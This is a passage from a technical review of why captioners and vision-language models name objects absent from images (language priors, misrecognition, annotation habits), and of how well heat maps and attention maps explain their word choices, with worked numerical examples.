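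The gradient for the previous word was about ten times as large as the gradient for the image. This fits the invented example, where changing the words had a far larger effect than changing the picture. The ratio doesn't measure relative importance, though, because the two gradients refer to vectors of different kinds and scales.

### Comparing errors with two simpler models

Rohrbach and colleagues, who proposed the CHAIR score for absent objects, approached the question from the errors. They trained an image model, which predicts COCO objects from the captioner's own visual features without any text, and a language model, which predicts the next word from the earlier words without any image. Then they checked which of the two would have made the captioner's mistake:

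image consistency of a word = p(word | image), according to the image model

language consistency of a word = 1 / (the word's rank in the language model's predictions)

In the paper's example, the caption is "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", but the image contains no fork. The image model predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table. The language model's top predictions for the last word were, in order, fork, spoon and bowl, so "fork" gets a language consistency of 1, while "spoon" would have got 1/2.

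They applied both measures to the full TopDown captioner and its stripped-down versions. Each row of this table removes one more component than the row above.

| Version of TopDown | CIDEr | Captions with an absent object |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 103.4 | 10.8% |
| Plain average instead of attention | 99.7 | 14.2% |
| No grid of image regions | 81.3 | 25.7% |
| One LSTM instead of two | 80.2 | 25.7% |
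| Image supplied only at the start | 85.1 | 23.6% |

The less a version hallucinated, the more its mistakes tended to resemble the image model's rather than the language model's. On a harder test, with pairs of objects that never appeared together in the training captions, every version had lower image consistency than on the standard test, while language consistency was similar across versions. During training, the errors of the last version in the table shifted from resembling the language model's to resembling the image model's, which suggests that such a network learns fluent phrasing before it makes much use of the picture.

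This is decent evidence that language priors cause many of the errors, but it is a correlation across a few versions of one network. The two simpler models also don't fully separate the influence of language from that of the image. The language model received words that the captioner had written from the photograph, so its "fork" also depends indirectly on the image. The image model learned its object labels partly from human captions, and it could have learned to predict a fork from a plate without detecting a fork.

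Invented objects also appeared late, at the sixth word on average in captions of about nine words. This is consistent with earlier words triggering them. The evidence would be stronger if compared with the average position of real objects, since short captions often end in a noun anyway.

Rohrbach and colleagues then built a version of TopDown that cannot name absent COCO objects, by setting the probability of those words close to zero. Its captions matched the ordinary ones up to the first invented object, after which the words differed 47.3% of the time. Inventing a cat sometimes led to an invented chair, and a dog to a frisbee. This shows how much later text depends on a single word, but not that false words are especially disruptive, because swapping one true word for another would also change some of what follows.

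### More training data

Captioners trained on millions of image-text pairs from the web still made these errors, but less often. In *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested several of these models after their developers had tuned them on COCO captions. About 10% of the models' captions for COCO images named an object that wasn't in the image. Results varied widely on NoCaps, which has many objects that COCO lacks. The error rate for the smaller version of VinVL rose from 10.0% on COCO to 21.2% on NoCaps, while the rate for the larger version of BLIP, which had about twenty times as many training pairs, rose only from 8.8% to 10.5%. The two test sets use different object lists, so the difference between the models is more informative than either model's increase.

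Self-critical training that rewards high CIDEr scores raised VinVL's rate on NoCaps from 21.2% to 32.1%. Dai and colleagues suspect that it encourages extra detail that is plausible but not faithful to the picture. After this training, one captioner described a chest of drawers "with a mirror on top" when there was no mirror.

They also varied the encoder while keeping the same type of text decoder. With encoders of nearly equal size, cutting the image into patches of 16 pixels instead of 32 lowered the share of COCO captions that mention an absent object from 17.9% to 14.7%. Better visual input therefore prevents some errors, either because the network misrecognises fewer things or because stronger visual evidence outweighs the phrasing patterns it has learned.

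### Longer captions from vision-language models

Vision-language models write paragraphs, which gives the earlier text more chance to outweigh the image. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) divides 1,500 captions by LLaVA-1.5 into separate claims. Of the objects mentioned in opening claims, 4.12% were absent from the image. The share was 6.81% for second claims and 9.74% for third claims, and it reached 17.92% for all later ones.

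The image's direct effect shrinks over the same stretch. Several groups measured the difference between the next word's probabilities with and without the image, keeping the earlier words fixed. *Countering the Over-Reliance Trap* (2026) reports that the two sets of probabilities converge as a caption gets longer, while invented objects increase. *NoLan* (2026) reports the same overall trend with some exceptions, which may come from words that don't name objects.

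But this convergence isn't necessarily a fault, as *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding* (2024) acknowledges. If the text already states everything relevant in the image, the model can continue correctly without using the image again. The direct effect would then be small and the total effect large, as in the fork example. The two trends could also move together for another reason, such as captions naming large, obvious objects first and small, uncertain ones later.

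Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens*, measured the direct effect separately for real and invented objects. They had a fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 describe 500 COCO images, then replaced each image with heavy noise and kept the caption fixed. Writing *p* for a token's probability with the clean image and *p*\* for its probability with the noisy one, they define

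visual dependence = (*p* − *p*\*) / max(*p*, *p*\*)

and treat values between −0.25 and 0.25 as no real dependence. The invented "fork" would score (0.40 − 0.36)/0.40 = 0.10 and fall in this group. So did most of the objects LLaVA mentioned, both the invented ones and the real ones. A small direct effect is therefore a poor alarm for errors. In their example, the first token of "Nintendo Wii console" depended on the image, but most of the rest followed with or without it.

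Shen and colleagues conclude that hallucinations of this kind come mainly from language generation, partly because about 95% of them appeared within three tokens of a token that didn't depend on the image. But most tokens don't depend on the image, so nearly every word in a caption probably has one nearby. Their results are consistent with a large role for language priors, but also with a model that misread the image in its first sentence and then wrote the rest to match that mistake.

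The answer evidently depends on how one measures influence, since other measures do separate real from invented words on average. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration* (2025) traces each word's relevance back through the network and finds that a much smaller share of it falls on the image when the word is invented.

### Blank and swapped images

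A cruder test removes the image and lets the model write from scratch, which measures the total effect. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) asked models questions about images without attaching any. The models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. On six standard benchmarks, four such models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without images. They did markedly worse when told there was no image and asked to guess, so a test that asks for guesses can underestimate how much a model gets right from text alone.

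These results show that a fluent, detailed description doesn't prove the model received an image, but they don't show that a model ignores an image it does receive. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that nobody can tell from the answer alone whether the model ignored the image, so it compares each answer with the one the model gives without the image. Even a match is ambiguous, because the image may support the same answer the model would give without it.

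Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, asked nine open-weight models 1,000 questions each, with black images in place of the photographs, and examined the models' probabilities as well as their answers. In 47.8% of cases the model refused to answer or said the image was blank. In 18.6% the black image made statements like "the image is completely black" more probable but hardly changed the probabilities behind the answer, which points to a language prior. In another 28.1% those probabilities did change, but the model still made up an answer. In the remaining 5.6% even the statements about a black image became only slightly more probable. An earlier version of the paper reported 75.9% made-up answers because it counted many refusals as made up.

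| Model | Correct with the real image | Made-up answers to a black image | Asserts an absent object when shown an unrelated image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.1% | 4.7% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.1% | 45.8% | 15.1% |
| Molmo2-4B | 71.3% | 99.4% | 37.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 68.1% | 14.2% | 37.8% |
| Pixtral-12B | 66.9% | 91.0% | 54.2% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Molmo2-4B are about equally accurate on real images but behave very differently on black ones. LLaVA-NeXT-7B does well with black images and badly with unrelated ones, so passing one test doesn't predict passing the other. A model may have learned to refuse blank images without learning to check what is in an ordinary photograph. The test with unrelated images is closer to what an auditor faces, because those images contain real objects, though none that the question mentions. However, the questions suggest objects to the model,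 which a plain request for a caption does not.

Removing only part of the visual input gives mixed results. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports that randomly deleting 75% of the image tokens lowered two models' performance by only about 3% on POPE, a test of yes/no questions about whether an object is present. The paper interprets this as a sign that the benchmark barely requires vision. But the remaining tokens came from all over the picture, and each already contained information from its surroundings, so they may have been enough. *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) removes all the image tokens partway through the network and finds that early removal harms captions much more than single-token answers.

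### Pictures that contradict habit

On an ordinary photograph, the image and the language prior usually support the same word, so researchers use test images where the two support different words. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) describes a set of edited photographs that give familiar objects the wrong colour or relative size. In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) instead used scenes that are rare but possible, collected from the web or generated. In one of their images, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum. When asked to read his answer, most of the models gave the correct total, 114.

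Ma and colleagues test models on 4,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model answers first without the image, which reveals its prior, and then with it. The researchers keep only the questions that the model got wrong without the image. The prior adherence rate is the share of these on which the model repeats its earlier answer. Because each answer is a single choice, there are no earlier words through which the image could affect it, so the direct and total effects are the same.

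| Model | Correct | Repeats its no-image answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.9% | 26.0% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.0% | 28.6% | 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.9% | 30.4% | 3.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | 21.5% | 72.1% | 6.4% |

The last column is the remainder after the other two. About six in seven of GPT-5.5's errors matched the answer it gave without the image. If its errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong options, one in three would have matched. This is strong evidence that a language prior affects recent models. The problem mostly improves with scale in the figures Ma and colleagues report, although they state that it does not. Within each of the six open model families, the largest model had a much lower rate than the smallest; in InternVL3.5, the rate fell from 51.5% at 2 billion parameters to 30.0% at 38 billion.

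Asking one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to reason step by step raised its rate from 42.7% to 47.7%. This reasoning puts the model's own text between the image and the answer, as a long caption does. Telling the model to focus on the image lowered the rate only to 40.6%.

A model could still repeat an answer because it sees poorly, since falling back on what is typical makes sense when a picture is unclear. *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) tests this by sampling eight answers per question instead of one. The chance that at least one was right rose by 15 to 22 points, and the paper concludes that the models had the visual evidence but the prior suppressed it. That seems plausible for some of the questions, although eight tries also give a model that is guessing more chances to be right.

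*Not Blind but Silenced* (Xiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that, during captioning, pastes an object that contradicts the scene into the photograph's background, such as a car on a soccer field, and compares the next-word probabilities with and without it. If the probabilities barely change, the method assumes that language priors dominate and penalises the words those priors favour. It also rewards words supported by image features that stay stable. Together these steps reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that mention an absent object from 48.3% to 40.4%. The test is weaker as a diagnosis because the pasted object leaves the main subject unchanged, so the probability of "ball" should barely change if the ball is really there.

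### Where language priors help

Test sets like the one from Ma and colleagues deliberately collect cases in which the usual answer is wrong, so a rate of 26% is weak evidence about errors on everyday photographs, where the usual answer is usually right. *From Captions to Visual Concepts and Back* (2014) describes an early captioner in which a detector proposes words and a language model searches for the most likely sentence that uses them. The language model served as a kind of common sense that could help weed out false detections. If the detector proposed "surfboard" for an ironing board in a laundry room, a good language model would assign a low probability to a sentence about a surfboard in a laundry room.

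Suppressing priors too strongly also does harm. In experiments by Xiao and colleagues, accuracy on POPE dropped steeply once the penalty exceeded twice its best setting. An auditor therefore shouldn't count every word with a small direct effect as a defect. A small effect is desirable for "of", but for "fork" it is a reason to check the image again.

### Three causes behind the same wrong word

Even a captioner that clearly relies on the picture can write "fork" for a plate without one. It may have misrecognized another object, perhaps a spoon, because the encoder's output for that object resembles its output for a fork. It may have followed a language prior, since "fork" tends to follow "broccoli and a". Or it may have learned an annotation habit from the people who wrote the training captions, who mentioned forks that weren't in view or named things loosely.

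| Cause | Does a model with only the image predict "fork"? | Does "fork" become less likely if the image changes and the caption stays? |
|---|---|---|
| Misrecognition | usually | usually |
| Language prior | usually not | little |
| Annotation habit | often, if it learned from the same captions | either way |

The table gives expected results, not measured ones, and causes can combine. Annotation habit is the hardest to identify because it can look like either of the other causes. If annotators often wrote "fork" for plated food, a network can learn to associate the look of the plate directly with the word. The direct effect would then be large and the image model would also predict "fork", even though the network had not mistaken a spoon for one. The network can also learn the habit from the phrasing of captions. Rohrbach and colleagues trained their language model on COCO captions, so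 its preference for "fork" may itself repeat what annotators wrote.

The dining table was the object that nearly every captioner hallucinated most frequently, often after the word "sitting" or "top". Three things could contribute to this. A person "sitting at a table" is a stock phrase, people use "table" for many kinds of furniture, and a flat surface at the edge of a photograph is easy to misread. Similar patterns can affect how captions describe people, including their gender.

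An auditor needs the training data to separate annotation habit from other causes. Counting how often human captions mention a fork when the photograph has none would show whether the model could have learned the habit from them, and retraining without those captions would show whether they affected its output. In a similar experiment, Shen and colleagues removed the training examples whose text depended most on the image by their measure, because they suspected that these contained more errors. The retrained models hallucinated less. So training text that is closely tied to an image can still teach a model to name things that aren't there.

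## What would make an explanation of a word correct?

Suppose a captioner writes "a man riding a snowboard" about a photograph of a man who is riding one, and the heat map for "snowboard" is bright on the snow and dark on the board. The map is right if the network wrote "snowboard" because it detected snow, even though most viewers would call the map wrong. A map that was bright on the board would hide the fact that this network may also write "snowboard" in captions for pictures of people on sledges.

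Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that people often confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. The map of the snow is faithful but implausible. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for example when a judge trusts such an explanation of why a program expects a defendant to reoffend.

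They argue that people can't judge faithfulness by looking at explanations, because anyone who knew how the model decided wouldn't need one. They also reject measuring faithfulness by whether explanations help users. In their invented example, a program highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would get better at spotting errors, although the highlights would show nothing about how the model decided.

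### Scoring two heat maps

Researchers calculate scores for heat maps. Some tests change the image and measure the model's response, and others compare the map with the regions where people marked objects.

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) define two tests that change the image. Deletion removes pixels in order, from the highest score on the map to the lowest, and plots the probability of the chosen output against the fraction of the image removed. A small area under the curve is good, because removing pixels that matter should make the probability fall early. Insertion starts from a blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, so a large area is good.

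Suppose the snowboard photograph consists of five equal patches: slope, rider, board, trees and sky. The words "a man riding a" stay fixed. Two heat maps rank the patches. The snow map ranks them in the order just given, and the board map swaps the slope and the board. The probabilities of "snowboard" are invented.

| Patches removed | Snow map | Board map |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
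| 2 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

From the third step on the columns agree, because both rankings have by then removed the same patches. Each step covers a fifth of the image. If straight lines join the points, the first and last values count half, and the areas are

snow map: 0.2 × (0.40 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.08 + 0.025) = 0.21

board map: 0.2 × (0.40 + 0.75 + 0.60 + 0.10 + 0.08 + 0.025) = 0.39

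The snow map scores better. For insertion, suppose the probability rises through 0.05, 0.55, 0.72, 0.78, 0.79 and 0.80 with the snow map's order, and through 0.05, 0.12, 0.25, 0.78, 0.79 and 0.80 with the board map's. The snow map's area is then 0.65 and the board map's is 0.47, so the snow map scores better again.

The simplest test with object labels is the pointing game, from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016). A map counts as a hit if its highest point lies on the named object, and the score is the share of hits. Some versions define the object's area by its bounding box and others by its outline, and *There and Back Again* (2020) also accepts points within 15 pixels of the object.

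Two other measures use the whole map. The share of positive relevance is the sum of the positive scores inside the object's box divided by the sum of all positive scores in the image. Mask overlap uses a threshold to split the map into marked and unmarked areas. It is the area that is both marked and inside the object's outline, divided by the total area that is marked, inside the outline, or both. This ratio is called intersection over union (IoU).

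Suppose the snow map's scores are 0.60 for the slope, 0.20 for the rider, 0.10 for the board, 0.06 for the trees and 0.04 for the sky. The board map has the same scores, except that the slope has 0.10 and the board has 0.60. For simplicity, the board fills its patch exactly, and patches that score above 0.15 count as marked.

| Test | Snow map | Board map | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.39 | snow map |
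| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.65 | 0.47 | snow map |
| Pointing game | miss | hit | board map |
| Positive relevance inside the board's box | 0.10 | 0.60 | board map |
| Overlap with the board's mask | 0 | 0.50 | board map |

Every test that uses object labels prefers the map that is wrong about the network.

### What object labels reward

Petsiuk and colleagues make the same point with a photograph of a car on a road. If a network recognises the car partly by the road, a faithful map marks the road and scores lower for it. A low score can mean either that the map is bad or that the network relies on context. A high score is better evidence for the map when there is independent reason to think that the network relies on the objects.

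Jacovi and Goldberg object to using human labels to test faithfulness, because explanations should cover a model's mistakes as well as its successes. The bench in Neural Baby Talk's caption was not in the image, so no annotator could have drawn a box around it. Object labels can test a word's map only if the word names something in the image, so they can't test the maps of invented words, which most need explaining.

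The scores also depend on the pictures. In the pointing game, with the same type of network, Petsiuk and colleagues scored 87% on PASCAL VOC photographs and 51% on COCO photographs, which often contain several kinds of object. A large object is also easy to hit by chance. *There and Back Again* therefore reports separate results for images in which the object covers less than a quarter of the area and at least one other kind of object appears.

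Scoring against boxes is more lenient than scoring against outlines because boxes include background. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, played the pointing game with an existing method, LLaVA-CAM, on captions by LLaVA-1.5. The highest point fell inside the object's box 25% of the time but inside its outline only 12%. The share of positive relevance can be a perfect 1 even for a map that marks only a single pixel of the board. That map would score low on overlap, but overlap changes with the threshold.

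### Masked images are unfamiliar images

Deletion and insertion need no object labels, but they give the network images unlike any it was trained on. A grey rectangle in place of the slope might resemble a wall, and this resemblance could cause part of the fall from 0.80 to 0.30. Petsiuk and colleagues note, for example, that a classifier may mistake an oval region on a plain canvas for a balloon.

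Scores also depend on how the tester fills the gaps in the image. Petsiuk and colleagues used a blurred canvas for insertion, which raised the scores of every method they compared. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings. Deletion scores from two papers are therefore hard to compare unless both used the same fill.

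In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large the problem can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test image with the average colour, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. So most of the information needed for the task was still in the images, and the original classifier failed mainly because it had never seen images like these.

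Remove and Retrain, or ROAR, tests an explanation method by using it to rank the pixels of every training and test image, replacing the top 10% with the average colour, and training a new network from scratch on the altered images. The test is repeated for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The better the ranking, the more accuracy the new networks should lose. Three common methods, including plain gradients, did no better than a random ranking, although all three had appeared to work when tested without retraining.

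The test takes a great deal of computation. Hooker and colleagues compared 18 methods on three image collections, which meant making 540 altered datasets and training five networks on each, or 2,700 training runs. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) and *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) later scaled the test down to CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images, because of the number of training runs. Repeating it with a large vision-language model would take far more computation. A captioner also produces a separate map for each word, so it isn't clear which pixels to remove from a training image.

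Even with unlimited computing power, retraining would test a different network from the one that produced the explanations, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. If someone removed the snow from every training photograph, a new captioner could learn to recognise the boards instead and write "snowboard" just as often. The snow map would then get a poor score, although it was faithful to the original network. ROAR measures whether the removed pixels held information that the rest of the image lacks, which may differ from what a given network used.

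It also seems to favour smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* reports that its method scored better after its maps were smoothed, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found a persistent bias of this kind.

### Heat maps that don't depend on the network

A less demanding check alters the network instead of the image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the heat maps. A heat map that explains what a network has learned should change when the learned weights are replaced.

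Maps from plain gradients changed, and so did those from Grad-CAM, which weights the network's late feature maps by their gradients. Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients on the way back to the image, produced nearly the same map throughout. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backprop's map by Grad-CAM's. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no training. This matters for captioning because Sun and colleagues adapted Guided Grad-CAM, among other methods, to explain captions.

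Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Guided Backprop still marked most of a handwritten digit, although such a network has learned nothing general about digits. Other methods, such as integrated gradients, were misleading in a subtler way. Integrated gradients adds up gradients over a series of images from blank to complete. After several groups of layers had been given random weights, viewers could still make out a bird in the explanation, but the signed scores no longer correlated with the original ones.

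*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results depend on the test images. In its modified test, each image contains several objects, only one of which determines the label, and different networks are trained to respond to different objects. Guided Backprop marked the relevant object in this test, and its maps for trained networks looked clearly different from its maps for random ones. Failing the original check is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed. A method's maps can also change with the weights and still mark the wrong things, so passing is weak evidence for the method.

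For a captioner, a useful variant would be to randomise only the decoder. If the map for "snowboard" stayed the same, the map could not depend on how the network chooses words.

### When the output is a sentence

Most of these tests come from image classification, where masking part of the image doesn't change the list of possible answers. A captioner, however, may write a different sentence about the masked image. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, argue that this makes such faithfulness tests invalid for vision-language models. The word under study may disappear or follow different words, so there is no stable probability to compare. They also think the tests require too much computation, because the model has to run again for every combination of word and region.

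They therefore score their method, TAM, on plausibility, measured by how closely its maps for nouns overlap the outlines of the named objects. A second measure rewards dark maps for function words, such as "the" or "and". This also assumes how the model should behave, in this case that it should not rely on the picture to produce those words. Lu and colleagues found that the "a" that opens a caption depends strongly on the picture, so a faithful map for that word would lose points.

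Chen and colleagues avoid the changing sentence by holding the caption fixed. Their method, EAGLE, looks for image regions that make a word probable on their own and improbable when hidden. They measure

p(word | masked image, request, original earlier words)

Petsiuk and colleagues already explained captions this way in 2018. The test measures the word's probability whether or not the network would still choose it, so the word can't vanish. The words before it are the same at every step, so the points on a deletion curve are comparable. The test also works for invented objects, which have no outline in the image. This answers the main objection from Li and colleagues, although the masked images are still unfamiliar to the network and are now paired with a sentence that may not fit them. EAGLE's good deletion and insertion scores also call for some caution, because its search optimises almost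 the same quantities.

Holding the caption fixed limits the measurement to the image's direct effect on a word. In the caption "a man on a snowy slope with a snowboard", the snow may have led to "snowboard" mainly through the words "snowy slope", and the snow map would then get a poor deletion score.

Letting the model rewrite its caption captures that indirect route. Sun and colleagues masked the 20 most relevant patches of an image and counted how often the target word disappeared from the new caption. But a word can disappear for trivial reasons, as when "snowboard" is replaced by "a snowboarder on a hill" and the caption still describes almost the same scene. To measure the influence of earlier words, they kept the caption fixed, removed the three most relevant of those words and measured the drop in the target word's probability. Combining the two kinds of fixed-caption test would recover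 some of the indirect effect. Hiding the slope should make "snowy" less probable, and deleting "snowy slope" from the text should make "snowboard" less probable.

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, try to include such routes in the heat map. In one of their examples, a police officer's cap ranks 164th of 176 image patches when they count only direct contributions to the answer, and second when they add up all routes through the words in between. People judge that the cap deserves a high rank, so the example mainly supports plausibility. They also report better deletion and insertion scores than seven earlier methods. These tests hold the whole response fixed and average over its tokens, so hiding a patch lowers the score if it directly affects any word. But they can't confirm that the patch influenced a particular word through the others.

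### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg point out that every explanation simplifies the model, so the two will always differ on some input. Critics can therefore reject any method by finding one counterexample, as many papers do. Jacovi and Goldberg propose measuring how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular kind of input. In captioning, a method might do well on nouns in short captions and badly on words late in a long paragraph, where more of the image's influence passes through the words already generated.

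There is no agreed way yet to measure whether an explanation of a word is correct. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because tests based on different assumptions lead to conclusions that vary across tasks and models. A claim that a heat map is faithful is therefore hard to interpret unless readers also know which test was used, how the tester filled the masked areas, and whether the caption stayed fixed.

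## Does an attention map show why a word was chosen?

Xu and colleagues also offered their captioner's attention weights as an explanation of its captions. For each word, they enlarged the 14 by 14 grid of weights by a factor of sixteen, blurred it and laid it over the photograph to visualise what the model "sees". The blurring makes the map look smooth, but the network has only one weight per grid position.

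"Show, Attend and Tell" concludes that its attention maps match human intuition very strongly. It also includes maps for mistaken captions, such as "A woman holding a clock in her hand" and "A man wearing a hat and a hat on a skateboard", and suggests that these give an idea of why the network went wrong. This evidence consists of examples, without measurements, and concerns whether the maps look plausible to people. Whether the maps faithfully show why the network chose a word depends on what it does with the attention weights.

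### A share of an average

An attention weight determines how much of a region's vector goes into the context vector. The region's effect on a word's score also depends on the content of its vector and on the layers that follow. Suppose a captioner is scoring the word "bird", and the layers after attention only add up their inputs. The numbers are invented.

| Region | Attention weight | Effect on the score at full weight | Contribution |
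|---|---|---|---|
| sky | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| bird | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| car | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.10 |

The sky is the brightest region on the map, but the bird contributes ten times as much to the score for "bird". The car makes "bird" less likely, which the map can't show because attention weights are never negative. Removing the sky raises the total score from 0.56 to 1.25, because the weights on the bird and the car grow to 0.75 and 0.25 so that they still add up to 1. Removing the bird instead lowers the score to −0.06.

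The last layer of Xu and colleagues' captioner adds up its inputs, so an auditor could calculate each region's contribution along the direct route from the context vector to the word. But the context vector also enters the LSTM, where the gates make its effect harder to separate. In a vision-language model, the output of attention passes through many more layers, so a region's effect is no longer its weight times a fixed number.

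The averaging version of that captioner also multiplies the whole context vector by a number between 0 and 1, which it computes from the hidden state. The attention weights add up to 1 whatever this number is, so the map looks just as bright when the number is near 0 and little information from the image gets through.

### Information that bypasses the map

A map shows what the decoder retrieved from the image at one step, but the LSTM also carries information forward from earlier steps. A region that received attention at the third word can therefore influence the ninth, even if it is dark on the ninth word's map. The map also leaves out the averaged image vector, which Xu and colleagues put into the starting memory and Lu and colleagues attach to every word.

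*Explaining transformer-based image captioning models* (Cornia, Baraldi and Cucchiara, 2022) reports a caption in which the image region with the skis scored highest one step before the captioner wrote "skis". The scores came from gradients, not attention weights, but the same delay could mislead someone who checks only the attention map for "skis".

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) directly tested whether image information can bypass the last step's attention, using a task in which a vision-language model reads a letter from an image. It identified 32 attention heads that retrieve the letter just before the model answers. Blocking these heads' attention to the image left the answer unchanged in 88.2% of cases, because the model had already read the letter at earlier tokens. An attention map of the last step would leave out those earlier readings.

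The locations an attention map highlights are also approximate, because each region vector or image token carries information from its surroundings. If the map highlights a patch of sky, the model may have retrieved evidence about the bird next to it.

### Combining heads and layers

Cornia and colleagues studied small transformer captioners, with two or three layers and eight attention heads per layer. Even so, three decoder layers produce 24 sets of weights over the image for every word. In one version, each decoder layer attends separately to the output of three encoder layers, which raises the number to 72. Cornia and colleagues consider such weights much harder to visualise than the single set in early captioners. They explain words with gradients instead, so their grounding scores are not evidence about attention maps.

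The simplest way to get a single map is to average all the heads, but different heads have different functions. In *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) identified a small set of heads that vision-language models need to find the region a text refers to. When they masked these heads, attention moved away from the object, and the models drew a box in the wrong place or gave a fluent answer that didn't fit the image. Averaging hundreds of heads could hide these few. A map of only these heads would be clearer, but Park and colleagues found them using an object-locating task, so the map may show how the model finds an object but not why it chose a word.

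Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), combines the layers. Each transformer layer adds the output of attention to the vector a token already has. Rollout represents this by assigning half the weight to the token itself and half to the attention weights, averaged over heads. If *A* is the table of averaged weights in a layer and *I* is the table that assigns each token entirely to itself, then

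*Â* = ½*A* + ½*I*

rollout = *Â*(last layer) × … × *Â*(first layer)

This multiplies the shares along each path through the network and adds up the paths.

Suppose a two-layer model has written "a man on a snowy slope with a" and is about to write "snowboard". In the second layer, the last "a" gives 0.6 of its attention to "snowy", 0.3 to the patch with the board and 0.1 to the patch with the slope. In the first layer, "snowy" gave 0.9 to the slope and 0.1 to the board. For simplicity, the patches and the last "a" attended only to themselves in the first layer. After halving, the shares are

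slope: 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.185

board: 0.15 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.165

The second layer's own map gives the board three times as much weight as the slope. Rollout puts the slope slightly ahead because it includes what reached the last token through "snowy". This helps with captions, because much of the image's influence passes through earlier words. But rollout still treats every weight as a positive contribution, so it would make the same mistake about the sky and the bird. It also leaves out the layers between the attention steps, which transform each token's vector.

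### Tokens that collect attention

Because the weights must add up to 1, a head has to distribute all its attention even when no token contains anything useful. In language models, much of this attention goes to a few tokens called attention sinks, often including the first token. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, looked for sinks among the image tokens of ten vision-language models. They used questions about small objects in large photographs, and counted a token as a sink if it lay outside the object and received at least 100 times the attention it would get if the attention on the image were spread evenly. In seven of the models, these sinks received a substantial part of the attention on the image.

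In four of the seven, the sinks held 29% to 77% of the attention on the image at the layer where they were strongest, but supplied only 3% to 16% of the attention output, measured by vector length. Their value vectors are so short that even a large weight adds little, as with the sky in the example above.

Zhang and colleagues then edited the sinks in these four models so that they no longer attracted attention. Accuracy changed by at most three points, but the maps changed a great deal. Before the edit, the most attended image token was never on the object in question. Afterwards, it was on the object in 16% to 72% of images, depending on the model. Most of the freed attention went to a sink in the text. When they forced it onto the image instead, attention on the object rose by up to 2.6 times, but accuracy still didn't change.

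The other three models with sinks belong to the Gemma 4 family, where the sinks work differently. Most layers in these models let a token attend only to a limited stretch of preceding tokens, so the question's tokens can't attend to the sink in the text. A few image tokens act as sinks instead, but their value vectors have ordinary lengths, and they supply most of the attention output in those layers. An auditor therefore can't dismiss a bright patch of background as a harmless sink without checking what it contributes in that model.

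### Maps that agree with people

In *Attention Correctness in Neural Image Captioning* (2017), Liu, Mao and colleagues measured how well attention maps agree with people. For photographs in which people had marked the region for each noun phrase in a caption, they calculated how much attention fell inside that region. A captioner of the kind Xu and colleagues built put more attention there than an even spread would, but much of its attention still fell outside. Training the attention to match the marked regions improved both the agreement and the caption scores. After such training, good agreement is weaker evidence that a map is a faithful explanation, because it results partly from the training objective.

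In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for vision-language models that answered questions about documents, receipts and text in photographs. The table shows the percentage of the time that a patch containing evidence people had marked received more attention than a patch without it, where chance is 50%.

| Model | First half of layers | Second half of layers | Selected layers, noise removed |
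|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 68.2 | 78.0 | 83.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 59.4 | 79.5 | 85.2 |
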